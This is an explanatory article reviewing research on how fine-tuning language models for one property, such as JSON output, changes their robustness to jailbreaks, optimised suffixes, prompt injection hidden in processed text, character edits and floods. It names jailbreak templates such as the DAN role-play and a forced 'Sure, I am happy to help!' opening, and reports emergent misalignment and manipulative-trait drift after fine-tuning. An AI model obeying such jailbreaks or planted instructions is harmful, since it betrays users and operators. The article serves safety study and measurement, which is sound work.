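# How fine-tuning a language model for one property changes its robustness to other attacks

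## What does it mean for fine-tuning to change robustness to other attacks?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to fit a general model to a narrow job, such as sorting support tickets or labeling messages safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for every input, so it can also change how the model responds to inputs the developer didn't consider. Some of those inputs are attacks, text that someone has written or altered to make the model misbehave. A model is robust to an attack to the extent that it still behaves as intended.

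A team might fine-tune a chat model to answer in JSON, a text format of named fields that other software can read. Its training examples are invoices paired with the matching JSON records, and none contains a harmful request or a hidden instruction. Before release, the team wants to know whether the model now complies more often with requests it used to refuse, and whether a sentence planted in an invoice can now steer it more easily. The team can't answer either question from the training data, because each weakness could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. This problem predates chat models. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reported that training image classifiers against one kind of distortion did not always improve their robustness to others and sometimes reduced it.

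### What the training optimises

Each training example pairs an input x with a target output y. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to make the target tokens more probable. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

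averaged over the training pairs. A target token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the loss is largest where the model's present habits depart from the target.

The form of the training target determines which tokens the loss covers. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small safety classifiers to write either a verdict alone or a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The loss covered two tokens per example for the verdict alone and an average of 37 for the longer answer. In both cases, it was computed only on the training pairs. Those pairs included no requests to build a weapon or invoices with hidden instructions, so behaviour on such inputs could improve or worsen without raising the loss.

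### LoRA, and why a small adapter can have large effects

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Many developers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. The constant α scales the update. Hu and colleagues note that with the Adam optimiser, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate.

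Rank limits how many independent directions the update can use, and so how much the adapter can store. In experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. A higher rank doesn't necessarily change the model more. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) reports that dividing the update by the rank slows learning as the rank grows, so much that large ranks do no better than very small ones.

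The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. The new weights are the old weights minus η times the gradient of the loss. The learning rate often matters more than the choice of method. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tuned it separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants, and the best results of all ten were within 1–2% of each other. A rate that is too high damages the model. One classifier that Alderete and colleagues trained with LoRA had a balanced accuracy (defined below) of 86.3–86.9% at between one eighth and one half of a conventional rate, 83.6% at the conventional rate and 68.0% at five times that rate. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is nearly constant across ranks, at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, whereas *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* describes a best rate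 that changes with rank. Two JSON models trained on identical invoices might therefore differ in robustness only because one was trained with a higher learning rate.

An adapter may do considerable damage to a model's other behavior even if it holds less than 1% of the model's weights. At rank 1, BA is a single column b times a single row a, and for an internal vector v the adapter adds αb(a·v). It therefore shifts the internal vector of any input along the direction b if that vector overlaps with a. This applies to jailbreaks as well as to ordinary inputs such as invoices.

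Experiments also show that tiny updates can have large effects, though the size of the effect depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning on target answers, the kind the JSON team uses, reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters.

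Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice and got misaligned answers to unrelated, harmless questions. But they saw no strong effect on a standard jailbreaking benchmark, where responses to harmful questions stayed largely the same. A small update can therefore change a model's behavior on many topics without much changing its robustness to a particular kind of attack. They also warn that the phenomenon is sensitive to surface features of the data. An apparently rapid recovery after retraining on good advice mostly vanished once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

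Fine-tuning can also degrade behaviour the model learned earlier. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces much of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions that the adapter adds to the weight matrices. Scaling them down after training significantly improved the model's fit to text like its pretraining data, with little loss of performance on the new task.

### The attack families

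An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. Six recur in the research on fine-tuning.

| Attack family | What the attacker does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | Asks plainly for something the model should refuse | The model complies |
| Jailbreak prompt | Rewrites or reframes such a request | The model complies with what it would normally refuse |
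| Optimised suffix | Appends text that an automated search has found | The model complies with what it would normally refuse |
| Prompt injection | Hides an instruction in material the model has to process | The model leaves its task or gives the attacker's answer |
| Character edits | Alters letters or their encoding, sometimes invisibly | The model loses an answer it had right |
| Flood | Surrounds the real text with irrelevant text | The model loses an answer it had right |

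*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful prompt. A direct request is then the case where the transformation changes nothing, and adding a suffix is one of many possible transformations. Prompt injection has a different victim. The user of the JSON service may be innocent, and the attacker is whoever wrote the invoice. Character edits and floods may contain no instructions.

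The attack families also seem to exploit different weaknesses. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked Laya, a model that reads a text and returns a probability for each of several named options. In a version they had fine-tuned, one set of injected commands made the model choose the attacker's option on 36.3% of the items it otherwise got right. Invisible characters throughout the text turned 72% of its right answers wrong, and 100 words of neutral boilerplate after the text did the same to 17%. The damage from character edits closely tracked the number of extra tokens they created. Injections depended instead on naming an option, since a command that named none steered the model on only 2.0% of items, compared with zero for an unrelated word. There is therefore little reason to expect one round of training to raise or lower robustness to all the families together.

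### Attack success, over-refusal and balanced accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants, so a lower rate means a more robust model. The judge that decides what counts as success may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another model.

The definition leaves open how to measure attack success. After Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on four attack families, 34 injected strings that were not in the training data succeeded on 5% of items on average. An attacker who could pick the best of the 34 for each item would succeed on 58%. Both figures are attack success rates for the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

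Fine-tuning makes the second condition harder to meet because it changes the form of the responses the judge reads. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on questions with one-letter or yes/no answers and then gave them harmful requests. The replies were largely incoherent, often a single character, yet Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of them unsafe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models responded to identical prompts with outright compliance, a refusal followed by compliance, derailment, or failure to keep to the task's format. A judge with only two labels can't distinguish all of these. The JSON team could have a similar problem if its model refuses inside a data field, where a phrase-matching judge may not recognise the refusal.

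A model can also reduce the success rate of jailbreaks to zero by refusing every request, so testers measure over-refusal too, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or flags as unsafe. The classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while a larger model with instructions but no extra training flagged 2–3%.

Plain accuracy can be similarly misleading for classifiers. ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, is 7.3% toxic, so a classifier that labels every prompt "safe" (majority-class collapse) is 92.7% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class. This classifier gets 100% on the safe prompts and 0% on the toxic ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

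### Robustness transfer

With these measures, the JSON team's question has a definite form. For a trained property P and an attack family a, robustness transfer is

T(P, a) = ASR(model fine-tuned for P, a) − ASR(control fine-tune, a)

where ASR is the attack success rate and the control fine-tune is a model trained with the same recipe and amount of data but without the property, since any further training might shift the rate. The result is in percentage points. A negative value means that the attack has become weaker, a positive value that it has become stronger.

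Suppose jailbreak prompts succeed on 20% of attempts against the control, injections on 30% and character edits on 25%. Against the JSON model, the rates are 32%, 18% and 25%. The differences between the two models' rates are in the top row of the table below, where all the numbers are invented.

| Trained property (invented numbers) | Jailbreak prompts | Prompt injection | Character edits | Average |
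|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in JSON | +12 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| One-word verdicts | +2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Resistance to injected sentences | −1 | −20 | +6 | −5 |

JSON training raises the jailbreak success rate by 12 percentage points, although the average in the last column shows no change and makes it look safer than training on one-word verdicts. That increase makes the model less safe for anyone running a public chatbot, but a company whose model only reads invoices from strangers might be very happy with it. In the bottom row, training meant to stop injections makes character edits more effective, which the average of −5 hides.

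A change in overall robustness can come almost entirely from one family of attacks. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that make decisions, compares two released versions of one model. Attack success was 2.6 points higher overall in the version with extra reasoning training. It was 7.5 points higher for hijacking attacks, and no other family changed by more than 0.7 points. The two versions differ in both reasoning supervision and reinforcement learning, and the comparison has no control fine-tune, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

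Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on texts with typos, look-alike letters and invisible characters, and compared it with a control trained on the same number of extra rows without those changes. Attacks with other unusual characters became 3.7 points weaker. Attacks using edited option descriptions and decoy options barely changed in strength (+0.1 points, with an interval that includes zero). Floods of neutral text became 6.2 points stronger, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 8.4. These results come from a single training run, but the 6.2-point increase is well above the average difference of 1.1 points between two runs of a related recipe.

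Even the sign of an average can depend on how many attacks of each kind the testers happened to write. The catalogue that Khan and P used has twelve unusual-character attacks and two floods. The average change across all fourteen attacks is −2.3 points, an apparent gain in robustness, but weighting the two families equally gives about +1.3, an apparent loss.

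## Does ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weaken a model's defences?

Fine-tuning on harmless data has made several chat models more likely to comply with plainly worded harmful requests. Estimates of the effect range from nothing measurable to more than 25 percentage points, and much of the variation seems to come from training settings and how researchers score the answers. There is less evidence on jailbreaks and optimised suffixes, and it mostly shows small losses in robustness.

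Researchers usually compare a fine-tuned model with the original, not with a control fine-tune. This comparison is useful to a team that wants to know how much any further training will weaken a model's defences, but it can't identify which property of the data caused a change. The open models in the main experiments have roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters and date from before 2026, so the results may not apply to larger or newer ones.

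### Direct harmful requests

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that most later work starts from. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published. Their harmless data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. For Llama they also used LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. They trained all of Llama's weights for one pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings.

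They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5, before and after training. The last row is for a deliberate attack that trained the model on ten harmful requests with harmful answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
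|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training. Harmless data weakened the models' defences much less than harmful data did. Even after training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a response with the top harmfulness score to fewer than a third of the requests. In both models and on every harmless dataset, the rate of harmful responses rose most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

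Harmfulness also depended on training settings. It generally rose when Qi and colleagues raised Llama's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the number of examples per training step from 128 to between 16 and 64. More epochs did not reliably increase it. Qi and colleagues suggest that an overfitted model also gets worse at giving harmful answers, in which case a low harmfulness rate may partly reflect lost ability. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists aggressive training settings among several rival explanations for this kind of safety loss.

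Later work has confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's defences, but not that the effect is usually large. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports "substantial safety degradation" in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after plain LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with LoRA, and the share of unsafe responses rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

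### Choosing the settings before measuring safety

The small increase that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found may have a lot to do with how they chose which model to test. They say that earlier experiments set the LoRA rank, learning rate and number of epochs more or less arbitrarily, and so may have tested models that nobody would want to use. They instead tested the version that did best on the task, because a developer would probably choose the same one.

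The researchers fine-tuned four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they tried four LoRA configurations, saved a version after each of five epochs, and selected the most accurate of the 20. They then asked this version 1,840 harmful questions from four safety benchmarks, all direct requests. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of responses that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, with the original model's rate in brackets.

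| Training task | Llama 1B (9.4%) | Llama 8B (5.1%) | Qwen 4B (27.0%) | Qwen 8B (6.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: maths with worked solutions | +1.8 | +1.8 | −18.6 | +0.2 |
| Science10k: science questions with reasoning | +1.4 | −1.5 | −12.9 | −1.1 |
| ARC: science questions with one-letter answers | +1.3 | +1.4 | +21.7 | +29.0 |
| BoolQ: reading questions with yes/no answers | +7.8 | +2.7 | −21.8 | +0.3 |

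Both alarming numbers are in the ARC row and are probably wrong, because Llama Guard misjudged many of these models' incoherent one-character replies. The same problem makes the BoolQ row hard to trust in either direction. In the two rows where models learned to write full answers, four of the eight rates of unsafe answers rose and four fell. No increase exceeded 1.8 percentage points, or about 33 of the 1,840 questions. The largest improvements were in Qwen 4B, which had the most room to improve because it initially answered more than a quarter of the questions unsafely.

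A model over-trained on a narrow answer format can therefore look more harmful than it is. Stopping early can also exaggerate the harm. Across most of these models and tasks, the share of unsafe answers rose during the first one or two epochs and fell later, while task accuracy kept rising, so a researcher who stops after one epoch could be measuring close to the peak. Qi and colleagues trained for one epoch, but with different models and datasets, so it's unclear how much this contributed to their results.

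Researchers who choose a model by its accuracy must still decide how to measure its safety, and the result can depend on the benchmark and the judge. After GSM8K training, Llama 8B's harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 1B on Alpaca, the share of responses that Llama Guard called unsafe fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the share that a second judge classed as complying with the request rose overall. Both results could be correct, since a model can answer a question about something dangerous without giving dangerous advice.

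### Engineered attacks

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) tested the same models with both direct requests and engineered attacks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six question-and-answer datasets, using LoRA at rank 16. One dataset was Alpaca, three covered electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. They stopped each run when its loss reached 1.3, to make the amount of training comparable across models.

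The engineered attacks were GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), AutoPrompt and PEZ, all from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and tools for attacking models with them. All three use the model's gradients to search for text that makes it comply, which requires access to the weights. Each attack had five attempts per request. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training data | Examples | Direct request | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ |
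|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 17.0 | 13.8 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| Legal | 500 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 |
| Harmful answers (LAT) | 4,948 | 57.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 |
| Harmful answers (circuit-breaker) | 4,994 | 62.3 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 58.8 |

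The direct requests were all 400 in HarmBench, while the attacks used a subset of 80, so numbers can be compared down a column but not across a row. Harmless training barely affected the results for direct requests. The largest change was three requests out of 400, and on 280 prompts from a second collection, no harmless dataset changed the result by more than one prompt. The three engineered attacks worked slightly better against the fine-tuned models, and their average success rate rose by 1.2 to 2.9 points.

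Pandey and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that legal and cybersecurity data make the model more vulnerable. The largest increase in attack success after fine-tuning on harmless data was 5 points, for GCG, which is a net four of the 80 requests. If fine-tuning had no real effect and each changed outcome was equally likely to go either way, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. In the legal model, three of the net four extra successes came from the copyright category, mostly requests for song lyrics and passages from books. GCG failed on every request in the crime category, before and after fine-tuning on each of the harmless datasets.

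Another of their experiments gives an idea of how much these rates fluctuate. They attacked the models at regular points during training with a method that directly adjusts the prompt's numerical representation. In the legal run, the attack's success rate fell from 66.3% to 57.5% between two versions of the model saved 50 training steps apart. That difference is larger than any that harmless data produced in the table.

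Harmless training raised the PEZ attack's success rate only slightly on two other models of about 7 billion parameters, by at most 1.0 point on Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.2 points on Falcon 7B. The changes were all increases or zero, which is some evidence of a real but small effect. General ability hardly changed. The original Llama model scored 68.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the four models with harmless training scored between 67.9% and 68.1%.

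### Which features of the data matter?

Pandey and colleagues also looked for features of the training data that might predict vulnerability. They computed 13 features for each dataset and measured how closely its rank on each feature matched its rank on attack success. The measure, Spearman's correlation, runs from −1 to 1. Six features came out as significant:

| Feature of the dataset | Correlation with attack success |
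|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 0.71 |
| Toxicity of the prompts | 0.71 |
| Toxicity of the answers | 0.70 |
| Variety of words in the prompts | 0.61 |
| Positive sentiment in the prompts | −0.66 |
| Variety of words in the answers | −0.71 |

Six datasets are too few to support much of a conclusion, even though these correlations look strong. The published p-value for answer length is 0.0009, which is what a correlation of 0.71 would give with 18 data points. This suggests the calculation included each dataset three times, once per attack. But the three results for a dataset come from the same model, and the dataset has only one average answer length. With six data points, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.11. A rank correlation over six items has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% test, and none of the 13 does. Testing 13 features on six datasets is also quite likely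 to produce a few high correlations by chance.

The two harmful datasets produced by far the most vulnerable models, but their answers are both more toxic and unusually long, averaging 123 and 374 tokens against 45 to 65 in the Alpaca, engineering and legal sets. The data therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of harmful content. Pandey and colleagues also ran a causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a feature's effect passes through changes in the model's internal representations. They attribute nearly all of the effect of prompt toxicity to such changes, but the analysis relies on the same six datasets and can't remove the overlap between features. Shortening the answers in a harmless dataset might well not make the fine-tuned model any more robust.

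### The training objective and the amount of data

Some of the same researchers later varied the loss function while keeping the task the same. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives using LoRA, with between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of training data. The researchers again used Llama 3.1 8B as their main model, and repeated parts of the work on Gemma and Qwen models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, engineering questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, legal reasoning and cybersecurity.

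Two of the alternatives to plain supervised training also use a rejected answer. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to a prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one, the gap between them is

Δ(x) = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as Vennemeyer and colleagues write it, minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and Δ is the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The loss depends only on this gap, so both answers can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a similar term to the supervised loss, which keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer.

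The other three objectives stay closer to supervised training. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each input. Inoculation prompting explicitly requests bad behaviour in half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will link the behaviour to the request and not show it elsewhere. KL-regularised training penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions.

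Vennemeyer and colleagues attacked each model with five jailbreak templates, including one that told the model to start with "Sure, I am happy to help!" and another that had it play a character called DAN, who can "do anything now". Attack success rates were similar across training objectives at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but diverged from about 200,000 tokens. On GSM8K, the DAN attack's success rate rose most for models trained with the supervised objective and DPO, and least for those trained with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model and 9.3% against the inoculated one. The inoculated model got 73.5% of maths answers right, compared with 60.0% for the ORPO model.

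Their averages over all five attacks and all amounts of data don't support their conclusion that supervised training and DPO are consistently more vulnerable than the other methods. Lower values in the table are safer.

| Objective | GSM8K (95% interval) | Range over the other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5% (±1.2) | 11.9–12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% (±1.3) | 10.9–12.3% |
| Conditional | 9.5% (±1.4) | 10.8–12.3% |
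| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% (±1.4) | 11.2–12.4% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% (±1.6) | 11.0–12.0% |
| ORPO | 6.8% (±1.0) | 11.5–11.9% |

On GSM8K, the supervised objective has a lower average than every alternative except ORPO, and the KL penalty, supposedly a protective method, has the highest. On the other three tasks, the differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are 1.7 to 1.9 points. Averaging over amounts of data could hide a gap that appears only in the longest runs, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. But they do mean that the evidence against supervised training comes largely from particular attacks at the larger budgets.

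ORPO's advantage may come from its training data rather than its loss function. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected examples for DPO and ORPO, which gave those models some safety training that the supervised model lacked. But on GSM8K, DPO did no better than supervised training, so the unsafe answers can't be the whole explanation. A team fine-tuning on invoices would have no unsafe answers to reject, so it may not get the same benefit from switching to ORPO.

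Jailbreak success also doesn't capture every change in the model. On tests for manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits, the supervised, DPO and inoculated models drifted towards these traits after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The ORPO and KL-regularised models showed no significant drift, although the KL-regularised models had the highest average jailbreak success of the six in GSM8K.

### Spoken requests

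Most of this evidence comes from text, so experiments with speech help test how far it generalises. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models that take spoken input, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. The main training data were harmless spoken questions with answers. The researchers then played the models 520 direct harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark in a synthetic voice and used a classifier to judge the written responses.

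They trained on random portions of the data and on portions chosen for their closeness to harmful requests. They turned each recording or its transcript into a vector and ranked the harmless questions by their distance to the nearest harmful request. The last column below shows the results for the quarter of questions closest in meaning to harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Random 25% | Random 50% | Random 75% | Closest 25% |
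|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% | 87.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 9.4% |

The 87.1% is an extreme case. A developer would be unlikely to train on such a selection by accident, and choosing data by closeness in meaning had nowhere near as large an effect on the other two models. The random samples are a better guide to ordinary fine-tuning, and they usually did harm too, raising compliance in 15 of 18 comparisons across AdvBench and a second benchmark. The size of the change varied erratically. Kimi-Audio became slightly safer after training on half the data and far less safe after training on three quarters of it, so a single run is weak evidence of how much safety a model will lose.

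The choice of harmless data matters in some models. When Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo on the quarter of the harmless questions farthest in meaning from harmful requests, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 7.7% to 3.3%. Qwen2.5-Omni's compliance rose to 5.2% whether it was trained on the farthest quarter or a random one.

The effect also depended on whether the training questions were text or audio. Training Audio Flamingo on transcripts of the closest quarter of the questions lowered its compliance with spoken harmful requests to 2.1%, while training it on recordings of the same questions raised it to 20.2%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts did more damage, with compliance at 16.4%, compared with 9.4% for the recordings. A dataset that is safe to use with one model may therefore weaken another, and inspecting the data for harmful content wouldn't reveal the difference.

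## Does the output format itself make the difference?

The output format probably matters, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the damage. In the most direct test, training a model to answer in JSON weakened its refusals more than training it on the same text as prose, but training on prose alone caused more than half of the damage. In other experiments, training on some narrow formats didn't increase the number of harmful answers.

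### Lists and mathematics in harmless data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless training examples that do the most damage to safety. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their similarity to ten harmful requests with harmful answers. One ranking compared the model's internal representations of the examples. The other compared gradients, which show how each example would change the weights. An example z with gradient g(z) scored

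⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

where g_harm is the average gradient for the harmful answers and g_safe the average for safe answers to the same requests. A high score means that training on z moves the weights towards harmful answers and away from safe ones.

They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time, gave it 520 harmful requests, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the responses. Before training, the attack success rate was 0%. The table shows averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

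| 100 training examples from Alpaca | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Closest to harmful data, by representation | 71.0% (2.0) |
| Highest-scoring, by gradient | 66.5% (5.5) |
| Lowest-scoring, by gradient | 3.8% (1.3) |
| Random lists | 39.4% (7.0) |
| Random maths | 56.3% (10.0) |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% (5.4) |

Many of the most damaging examples were lists or maths questions. The Alpaca examples ranked highest by representation were all lists or bullet points. Randomly chosen lists and maths questions also did more damage than a random sample of all the data.

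Most of this evidence is correlational. He and colleagues found their random lists and maths questions by searching the instructions for phrases such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate", so these examples could also differ from the others in subject, length and the kind of help requested. Maths also isn't really a format, since the answer may be a single number or a full sentence.

The last row of the table is better evidence, because He and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the answers. Their rewriting was crude, and in one published example it only added "1." to the start of an essay about voting. If changes like that can quadruple the success rate, the first few characters of an answer may matter more than the structure of the rest.

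### The same content as prose, lists and JSON

Okuda and Tsuruoka (2026), at the University of Tokyo, ran a larger test with tighter control over the content, reported in *ファインチューニングにおける学習データの形式情報が LLM の安全性に与える影響* (roughly, "How the format of fine-tuning data affects LLM safety"). They call the earlier work by He and colleagues purely correlational, which overlooks its rewriting experiment.

Their training data were 1,425 how-to texts from WikiSum, a summarisation dataset. They kept the instructions the same and mechanically produced three versions of every answer: the original prose, a list with each sentence on its own line after a hyphen, and a JSON array of the sentences named "procedure". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each version, using rank-16 LoRA on a copy of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Each run made two passes through the data at a learning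 rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

They then gave the models 1,320 harmful requests from four collections. An untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored the responses from 1 to 5, and Okuda and Tsuruoka counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. Qi and colleagues counted only a score of 5 as harmful, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

| Form of the training answers | Attack success | Change from original model | Change from prose |
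|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.0% | – | – |
| Prose | 45.1% | +39.1 | – |
| Lists | 61.2% | +55.2 | +16.1 |
| JSON | 72.0% | +66.0 | +26.9 |

The prose model is the control fine-tune here. JSON training produced a 66-point rise, but prose training alone produced a rise of 39.1 points, so the robustness transfer from JSON is +26.9 percentage points. A team that compared its JSON model only with the original model would overestimate the effect of the format by a factor of about two and a half.

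It's unclear why the prose did so much harm. Pandey and colleagues trained the same base model on four other harmless datasets and saw almost no change on direct requests. How-to texts may resemble the answers that harmful requests ask for, or they may resemble the model's original safety training, a resemblance that *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies as a risk factor. Okuda and Tsuruoka used only one kind of content, so their results can't show the cause.

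They attribute the gap between formats to the model overfitting to whatever is easiest to learn, and say the resulting habit of producing JSON overrides its tendency to refuse. They point out that training loss was lowest for JSON. But if the loss is an average over tokens, as it usually is, JSON's many predictable quotation marks and commas would lower it even without overfitting.

The effect was smaller in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where JSON training raised attack success from 3.3% to 22.7%. Stricter formats again led to larger increases, so the ranking is less likely to be due to chance.

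With 1,320 requests, the margin of error on the difference between JSON and prose is only about 4 points. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because Okuda and Tsuruoka don't report repeating the training with different random seeds. When He and colleagues trained on random examples, with or without the list rewriting, the standard deviation between runs was 5 to 9 points. If Okuda and Tsuruoka's runs varied as much, the 27-point gap between JSON and prose would probably be too large for that variation to explain, but the 11-point gap between JSON and lists might not be.

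The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, could also have inflated or hidden part of the effect. It may score a harmful answer differently when the answer is inside brackets and field names, or it may score an empty template as compliance. Converting responses to plain text before judging would remove much of this problem. The paper appeared in conference proceedings without peer review. It tested only direct requests, so it provides no evidence about whether training a model to write JSON makes it easier to steer with an instruction hidden in an invoice.

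### Taking the format out again

In their second test, Okuda and Tsuruoka tried to keep the format out of the model's weights. They used ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning), a method from *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) originally developed it to stop models from using a newly learned format where it didn't belong. For example, after they trained mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, for 300 steps on a task with the answers "True" and "False", it also gave those answers to 90% of trivia questions.

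Wang and colleagues also found that the model learned the format before the task. They shuffled the labels in a copy of the data, so training on it could teach the format but not the right answers. At the start of training, the gradients from the real and shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2. This suggested that a separate component could learn the format first, leaving the model's weights to learn the task.

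As Okuda and Tsuruoka applied it, ProMoT has three steps:

1. Freeze the model's weights θ and put a soft prompt p in front of every input. A soft prompt is a short series of trainable vectors that take the place of words. Training adjusts only these vectors: p* = argmin over p of −Σ log P(y | p, x; θ). Okuda and Tsuruoka used 32 vectors and half a pass through the data.
2. Freeze the soft prompt and train the weights with it still in place: θ′ = argmin over θ of −Σ log P(y | p*, x; θ). The soft prompt already makes the format predictable, so the weights should have little left to learn about it.
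3. Remove the soft prompt and use the trained weights alone.

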